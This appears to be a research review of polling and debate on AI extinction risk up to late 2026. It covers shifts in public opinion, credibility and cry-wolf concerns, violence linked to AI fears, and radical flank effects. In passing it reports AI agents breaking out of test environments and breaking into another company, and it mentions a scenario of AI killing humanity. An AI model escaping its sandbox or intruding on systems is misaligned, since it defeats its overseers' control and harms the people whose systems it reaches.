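Monmouth University's polls go back further. In 2015, 44% of Americans were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and in January 2023, 55% were, so many Americans were already worried before the pause letter. Much of the rise may have come from ChatGPT, which was two months old in January 2023, or from the years of progress before it. The drop from Monmouth's 55% to YouGov's 46% does not mean that the letter reassured anyone, because Monmouth asked whether AI *could* threaten humanity, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about whether it *will* end humanity.

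Monmouth's 2015 poll has the same weakness as YouGov's first. It was taken the year after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave their best-known warnings, so it can't show what people thought beforehand.

### Liberals changed their minds and conservatives did not

Concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives, a difference that the overall figures don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026.

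Most of that gap may be recent. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. These figures can't be compared exactly with the ones for ideology, because many Democrats are not liberals. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. AI had more competition among Democrats, 56% of whom chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

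If the warnings had persuaded people by argument alone, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Liberals may have been reacting partly to President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of his performance on AI in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It quotes a Utah science teacher who described Trump's policy as letting companies "do whatever they want". People who already distrust a president may come to distrust a technology he favours, though none of these polls tested that explanation.

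The division is still smaller than the one over climate change. In the same poll, people in both parties worried about the speed of AI, and few people thought either party would handle it better. But a broader question about risk already divides voters more sharply. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In 2023 a critic of Yudkowsky's op-ed feared that it would polarise the subject, but if it did, the effect took about three years to appear.

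### Several polls in one month

Pollsters asked about AI soon after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

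The gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% six months later does not show a 28-point rise. Quinnipiac asked whether AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sensibly say yes to that. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Nor does the 73% show a fall in concern since March, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% concerned about AI, because the March question was about AI in general.

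Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the figure was 53%. Between the two polls, AI agents broke out of their test environments and Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, but opinion on this question barely changed.

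People's views about what to do were firmer than their fears. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of AI, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. That 30% is probably the closest measure of support in 2026 for the pause letter's demand.

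### Believing it and caring about it

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, which is different from what they believe about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) measured both in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

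That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% did. The published figures are rounded, so there may be no difference. Expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a political priority.

Perhaps some people tell a pollster that extinction is likely without quite meaning it, and others mean it but see nothing a politician could do. People also worry more about immediate problems. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, held by 64% of respondents. In YouGov's April poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, and 18% about the end of the human race. When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota,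 about AI, he described self-driving trucks running on the I-35 motorway all day and night.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, expects opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. He compared AI to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make people care about AI. The Argument finished its interviews before the summer's break-outs and Coxon's resignation, so its 6% is a useful baseline for later polls that ask the same question.

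### How to credit a change to one episode

The simplest method is to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after a warning. This works only if little else happens in between and the polls are big enough to detect the change. For two polls of n people each, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5/n),

so a pollster needs about 4,800 people in each poll before a change of 2 points stands out from chance.

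Most warnings would change the national figure by less than that. TIME had about 1.6 million print readers in 2023, roughly 0.6% of American adults. If all of them had read Yudkowsky's op-ed, and it had raised the share of them who were concerned by 10 points, the national figure would have risen by 0.06 points. The op-ed reached many more people online, but even if a tenth of the country had read it, the same effect would have raised the national figure by only 1 point. A warning may therefore have persuaded some people even if the polls stayed flat.

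A researcher can also compare people who saw the warning with people who did not, but the two groups probably differed before the warning. In the 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Reading about AI may have worried them, or they may have started reading because they were already worried.

Interviewing the same people before and after an op-ed helps to estimate its effect. Suppose concern rises from 50% to 60% among readers and from 40% to 45% among non-readers. Readers' concern would probably have risen 5 points without the op-ed, so its estimated effect is the other 5 points. Even this estimate is too high if the readers also saw more of that month's other AI news, as they probably did.

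Experiments that randomise messages avoid this difficulty. Researchers choose at random who reads the warning, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any difference larger than chance comes from the message. But participants read a text the researchers chose, usually alone, and answer minutes later. These experiments therefore estimate how a text affects someone who reads it. They do not show how many people would have chosen to read it, whether they would have argued about it with friends, or whether they would remember it at an election.

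### What the polls allow for each episode

No poll can separate the effects of the pause letter, the TIME op-ed and GPT-4, because the letter and the op-ed appeared a day apart, two weeks after GPT-4. But in its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested the effect of mentioning the letter by randomly assigning 1,000 people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% when it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Each group had about 330 people, so differences under 7 or 8 points may be due to chance. Many participants had presumably already heard of the letter, which would have reduced the differences.

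A week earlier, 69% had been in favour when the question mentioned the signatories. The letter may have had a brief effect that was already fading, but the two polls also differed in their respondents and question order.

The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023. YouGov found concern at 43% that November, 3 points lower than in April, so there is no sign that the statement increased concern. In a July poll, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the statement's wording, but nobody had asked them about it before the heads of the AI companies signed it. By the end of 2024, any alarm from the spring of 2023 had faded. Gallup (2026) describes attitudes to AI as improving over the two years before 2026, so people may have been getting used to chatbots.

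Concern about extinction recovered fastest in YouGov's series when none of these episodes took place. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. General opinion of AI was worsening at the same time, with the share who expected it to harm society rising from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. By April 2026 both figures had levelled off, at 45% for extinction and 46% for harm to society. Fear of extinction seems to rise and fall with people's general feelings about AI, regardless of what the people giving the warnings do.

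Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book came out in September 2025, and the call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October. Between June 2025 and April 2026, concern rose by 2 points, well within the margin of error. Even if the book persuaded most of its readers, a poll of 1,100 people might not detect the change.

Coxon had by far the largest audience, so he should have had the best chance of moving the polls. YouGov's September headline said that concerns were rising quickly, but Quinnipiac's repeated question showed no rise since March. YouGov found that 61% of liberals feared extinction, but it may have interviewed many of them before Coxon resigned. Other events could also have moved opinion. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns. Fortune reported that by September at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre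 in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that until Coxon's posts, the backlash against AI had mostly been about jobs, fake videos, power bills and data centres.

Young people were also growing warier of AI before Coxon's posts. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found this in June, along with more worry about jobs. To isolate Coxon's effect, a pollster would have needed to interview a large group in the first week of September, interview the same people a week later, and compare those who had seen his posts with those who had not.

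### An hour with Nate Soares

One survey measured people's views immediately before and after they heard the argument. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

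They asked attendees to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

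People who had heard less about the argument beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to counterarguments, such as the argument that models trained on human writing may understand human values better, but accept that two people are weak evidence.

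This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the danger to newcomers, but the audience was very different from the public. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question, the median answer was 5%.

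No comparison group spent the hour hearing something else, such as a sceptic's talk. People who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody asked them again a month later. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, though the report lists most of these limits. The poll is decent evidence that an hour of explanation can change the views of interested newcomers, but it is almost no evidence of how an op-ed or a viral post affects everyone else.

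### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Timnit Gebru and other critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their analysis plans in advance and ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

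The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. The sample was more than 100 times the size of the Harvard one, and random assignment makes the experiment far better evidence of cause and effect. The result is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing superintelligence must make them less concerned about biased software or lost jobs.

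But the critics' complaint was partly about reporters and legislators, whose attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a Senate committee that devotes a morning to extinction can't use it to discuss the workers who filter a model's outputs. Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried readers felt just after seeing a few headlines. Testing the rest of the complaint would require counting what reporters and committees dropped when they took up extinction.

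## Have the warnings cost the field its credibility?

In national polls, Americans fear extinction by AI about as much as they did in 2023, but they could have that fear and still think less of the people who warn about it. The polls also include very few AI researchers, officials or reporters, whose trust the field needs most.

### Did the field cry wolf?

In a 2023 post, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. The author thought AI capable of killing everyone was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 AI would have led to useful products and some ordinary harm but no catastrophe, and the uproar of 2023 would look foolish. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and advocates would struggle to win them back just as the real danger approached.

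Some readers replied that AI would keep producing startling things, so nobody would feel cheated. Another reader expected people to enjoy the products, decide they were harmless, and accuse the "doomers" of crying wolf.

In August 2025 the gloomy forecast seemed to be coming true. OpenAI had just botched the launch of GPT-5, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and pull far ahead of the others, but the leading models had similar capabilities. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* made a similar point about training computation. Several Chinese companies had released models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which PauseAI wants to stop, and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks"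 had followed.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that officials like Sacks might get a false sense of security. Progress had not slowed, because GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Congress was talking about extinction. The forum post could still be proved right by 2028, but so far the readers who expected startling progress have been more accurate.

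### Probabilities, dates and demands

Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. If humanity survives to 2036, that won't show he was wrong, though critics may be tempted to say so. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster still thinks survival is nine times as likely.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 10%, as Hubinger says, or 1%, as a sceptic says. After ten safe years, her confidence in Hubinger's figure should be

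0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%,

down from 50%. Three safe decades at the same risk would bring it down to only 43%. If he had said 95%, a single safe decade would cut her confidence in him to about 5%. A modest probability is therefore very hard to refute by surviving, which sceptics understandably find maddening. They have to judge it on other evidence, such as whether AI systems deceive their operators more often as they become more capable.

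Jacob Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, only the word "could". In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) tested how people judge forecasters after an improbable event happens. Participants thought better of forecasters who had given the event a 20% chance than of those who had called it "unlikely". A warning about an AI catastrophe that never happens is the reverse case, but the result suggests that forecasters protect their reputations better by giving a numerical probability than by describing it in words.

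"AI 2027", a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Its title has already given the psychologist Steven Pinker a deadline to quote. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that it was only the forecasters' single most likely year and that their median was later. The killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so a peaceful 2027 would not refute it. But the forecasters chose the title, and they can hardly complain if people hold them to that date. Pinker had expressed the same doubts in a 2018 book, so he would have been a critic whatever the title.

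Many supposed false predictions are actually demands for regulation. Another forum member asked Twitter users for specific forecasts of AI disaster that had already failed. None of the replies qualified, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. People mostly pointed to proposals to regulate models above a certain size. Someone can support such a limit as a precaution without predicting that the next model above it will cause a disaster. Still, advocates make the two easy to confuse when they set the limit so low that companies pass it within months.

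Anyone who looks back on a warning of extinction will have seen it fail to come true, whether the warning was foolish, the risk was real but happened not to materialise, or people heeded the warning and prevented the disaster. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", a flaw in how computers stored dates. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the worry had been for nothing.

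### What happens after a false tornado warning

Weather forecasters have studied this problem for decades, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they did not see their warnings as less accurate. Trainor and colleagues also cite the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found 29% to 40% more deaths and injuries in areas with many false alarms.

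However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no link between a county's false tornado alarms and whether people took shelter. It drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a controlled experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt icy roads, some with advice from a computer. Those who got advice followed it less when 68% of the warnings were false than when 64% were, though the effect was moderate. Warnings worked best when they included a probability.

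Failing to warn of a disaster can damage credibility more than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic* compares the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with the failure to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. No major eruption followed at La Soufrière, but experts later judged the evacuation justified. The failure in Colombia still draws criticism. The paper argues that people lose patience fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

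Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI extinction. A tornado warning expires within the hour and the people who heard it may hear dozens more, while a warning about extinction remains unresolved for decades. Heeding it might also mean giving up a new technology, not just taking shelter for an evening. But the research gives little reason to think that one deadline passing without disaster would destroy the field's credibility. Repeated missed deadlines might weaken it, especially if advocates don't say how likely they think the disaster is.

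### Is doom a sales pitch?

Coxon's resignation revived the old suspicion that talk of doom is marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that a risk can be real and still help to sell shares. Companies worth trillions need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation could surely also do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio thought that warnings from Coxon and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

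The science writer Philip Ball made a broader accusation that month in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He wrote that the industry had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else could understand, so reporters assumed that insiders knew best and asked too little about where their claims came from. A BBC interviewer could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable".

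The charge is most plausible when an executive gives the warning, and weaker when the speaker has fewer ties to the company. Coxon gave up shares by leaving, and Hinton had left Google. Ball's own list of earlier warnings includes Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom was selling a chatbot. Philosophers were telling this story before the industry had a product, so the industry can't have imposed it.

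Serazio and Ball can both accept that the speakers are sincere. Serazio allows that the advertising may be unintended, and Ball thinks the executives have come to believe their own myth. A resignation may show that a speaker is sincere, but it can't settle whether warnings work as advertising. That depends on whether investors pay more, or customers buy more, after a warning, which would be worth finding out. The more than 70 AI commercials that Serazio studied had themes of efficiency and empowerment, which suggests that marketing departments doubt that fear sells their products. Companies that want to frighten people usually pick a competitor's product, as Thomas Edison did when he campaigned against alternating current. A warning also harms a company's business when it leads senators to write bills to block the product.

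The field still loses listeners because of the accusation, especially when the people giving the warnings work for a lab. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the blogger Alex Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg accepted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) that the warnings were sincere, but thought their tone made that hard to believe. He wrote that Hubinger had mentioned the possible death of everyone "as if it were a fun little factoid", whereas most people who expected that would be frantic and would hardly take a job at the company. Other critics have accused the field of hysteria since 2023, so its members can't satisfy everyone by changing their tone.

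### The quarrel with AI ethics researchers

Fear of extinction does not seem to make readers worry less about other things, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other ethics researchers also compete with the field for grants, jobs and meetings with ministers.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) sets out the complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers object that people worried about extinction assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow set of rich, highly educated backgrounds, and are better organised at recruiting students and placing sympathisers close to people in power. Some of these researchers had lost jobs for raising problems at companies that now at least say they take extinction risk seriously, and then saw members of the other camp gloat about their own press coverage.

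People worried about extinction answer that their critics dismiss the danger with insults such as "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments. They say the two causes need not compete for money, and they resent what they see as professional punishment for raising a concern in good faith.

The pause letter worsened these tensions, which were already several years old, and its misuse of Bender and her colleagues' paper was avoidable. The 2023 forum post included a selfish reason for treating ethics researchers better, which was that in five years they might look like the ones who had been right.

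The field probably lost some useful allies because of the quarrel. Bristow and colleagues note that both camps distrust the technology companies and support many of the same policies. A legislator who wants independent audits would be better off hearing from both camps than watching them discredit each other. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised immediate risks such as chatbot addiction at a public discussion. When someone objected that everyone already knew about those, she replied that she kept seeing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

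### The word "doomer"

Opponents of regulation often call anyone who warns about extinction a doomer. The word covers a lab employee who puts the risk at 10%, a campaigner who wants every model destroyed, and a professor who wants audits, so listeners are more likely to judge them as a group.

Sacks used it in his post of August 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he equated demands for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. Sacks had been a technology investor before he joined the White House, and the administration already favoured deregulation. He would very likely have opposed new rules even if nobody had written to TIME, but the warnings gave him a convenient name for his opponents.

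Some critics tie their hostility to particular episodes. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* traced the backlash to the letters calling for a pause, television interviews about extinction, and the executive order on AI that President Biden then signed. In this account, the doomers may be sincere, but others exploit them. A campaign that reaches the president will attract opponents, so part of this backlash resulted from the campaign's success.

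Friendly reporters also use the word "doomer", and it may be somewhat less insulting when newspapers apply it to a Nobel laureate like Hinton. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* uses it for a group that includes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and introduces respectful interviews with them. In the same month as Sacks's post, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) in The Atlantic described the doomers as more panicked and "harder to dismiss".

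By the autumn of 2026 some opponents were instead claiming that the warnings were too well organised. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleged that a network of donors, nonprofits and political committees had planned a campaign for a slowdown.

### Violence and who got the blame

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he carried a document announcing a plan to kill Altman and referring to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. He has pleaded not guilty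 to charges including attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported new details about his mental health.

Within two days of the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the doomers should look at "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the field, blamed Yudkowsky by name. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. But Mother Jones (2026) reported that Altman himself had at first suggested, without evidence, that an unflattering magazine profile led to the attack.

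Campaign groups responded quickly to the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned it and disclosed that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told it would. PauseAI also argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no such group act alone. This is plausible, though a group in PauseAI's position would naturally believe it.

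Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, gave the most useful reply. He thought it was wrong to blame the field, but admitted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, and that the field therefore has to keep working to prevent this misreading.

In November 2025, callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted a colleague during an argument in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI removed him, warned security teams at AI companies and publicly appealed for him to get in touch. Five months later he was still missing. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had expelled him and his co-founder well before the threat because they wanted to break the law. Even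 so, reporters had to explain after the firebombing that PauseAI and Stop AI were different groups.

Many threats had nothing to do with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and a note under his doormat read "No data centers". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), experts partly blame the extremism on the industry's habit of calling AI disruptive and inevitable, which can make people desperate.

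The document is evidence that fear of extinction played a part in the attack on Altman's house. It does not connect the attack to any particular letter or op-ed, and millions of people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. But the accusation is damaging even if unfair, and it would not have existed without the attack, unlike Pinker's doubts or Sacks's dislike of regulation.

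### Whose trust has the field lost?

The best recent survey of AI researchers, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), covers their beliefs about the danger. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same Cambridge fellowship programme.

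Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. An expert can think that the people giving the warnings exaggerate and still want colleagues to take the problem seriously, so those people can lose credibility without experts dismissing the risks.

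Many respondents barely knew the argument that AI could cause extinction. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power, and the argument depends on it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better, but people may be unfamiliar with the concepts because they find the subject silly and don't read about it. The percentages are rough, since only one in ten people responded and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

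None of Field's nine statements was about whether respondents trusted the people who warn about AI, or whether a letter or op-ed had changed their opinion of those people. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers or officials about this, so claims that an episode ruined the field's reputation among experts rest on anecdotes, as do claims that it did no harm.

Officials' actions are better evidence than their statements. Sacks and Krishnan publicly attacked the doomers, and the firebombing gave nervous senators an excuse to avoid them. Yet five months later senators from both parties were discussing extinction, and the administration went on to vet advanced models. The summer's accidents mattered more than any trust the field had lost in Washington.

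Journalists' opinions of the warnings have been mixed. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a conference panel that people were starting to discount them because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Less than two years later, Ball complained that reporters believed the warnings too readily.

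## Do extreme voices hurt or help moderate ones?

A campaigner who wants every AI model destroyed may discredit a professor who only wants audits, but he may also make her look reasonable. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, which is a change in support for moderate groups caused by extreme ones.

### Donations to civil rights groups

The term comes from research on the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, the sociologist Herbert Haines argued that black radicals had helped the mainstream organisations, although many people believed they had set the movement back by provoking whites.

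Haines's evidence came from donations to seven major civil rights organisations (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). The donors included churches, labour unions, foundations and corporations (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*). Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate groups when more radical ones were active. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest, gives the example of Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which it says brought the older NAACP more white money. King's group was the more radical of the two, though a few years later King looked moderate beside the Black Panthers.

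Donations can't show whether radical groups contributed to moderate groups' success or arose because of it. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is getting all the attention. Other studies of real movements found no positive or negative effect of radical groups on moderate ones.

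### Experiments with invented groups

The three researchers ran two online experiments to separate cause from effect. Participants first read about a campaign group that had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics. They then all read the same description of a second group, which was moderate.

The first experiment was about animal rights. The moderate demand was less cruel farming, and the radical demand was that people stop eating animals. Moderate activists marched and held teach-ins, while radical ones blocked traffic, threw animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, about climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical activists damaged company property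 and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table shows average support for the second, moderate group.

| What the first group did | Animal rights (1,116 people, 7-point scale) | Climate (1,656 people, 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate demands | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical demands | 5.15 | 71.5 |

Radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. This means there is about a 54% chance that a random participant who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a random participant who did not. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support.

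Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. Participants who read about people throwing stones thought the moderate group's own tactics less radical and identified with it more. This was equally true of Republicans and Democrats, and support for the wider cause did not fall. The researchers suspect that demands matter less than tactics because outsiders judge activists more by what they do than by what they say they want.

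In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained. Radical demands lowered it by 1.93 points. In the climate experiment, moderates seemed to gain less when the other group was radical in both tactics and demands (2.6 points) than when only its tactics were radical (5.1 points), though that difference may be due to chance.

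The experiments probably favour contrast, as the researchers admit, because participants read about both groups in one sitting. Someone who hears about the radicals in March and the moderates in June may remember only that both were animal rights activists. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two further experiments, about a British campaign over university catering and an American one against fracking. A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the first, but in the second it only reduced support for the radicals.

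### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above the road. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had YouGov survey 1,741 people three days before the protests began and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in a scientific journal in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Brent Simpson had also led the experiments, so the study wasn't a fully independent check on them.

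Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone is weak evidence that the protests helped, because a UN climate summit opened the day before them. But the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. Their support for climate policies did not rise, though it probably would have if they had just been following the summit.

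However, the link was weak. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in the survey's own units, the rise in awareness would account for about a third of the small rise in support. Respondents also answered questions about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. There were also signs of polarisation, since people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth tended to turn against climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil.

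A German study found a clearer split between audiences. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate attitudes to Fridays for Future, the moderate youth climate movement, in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They compared the effects of news about Last Generation, a group that blocks roads, and news about Fridays for Future itself. Over 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with friendlier articles about the moderates and friendlier comments on left-leaning sites, but more hostile comments on right-leaning ones. The gains disappeared over longer periods.

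### What extreme protest costs

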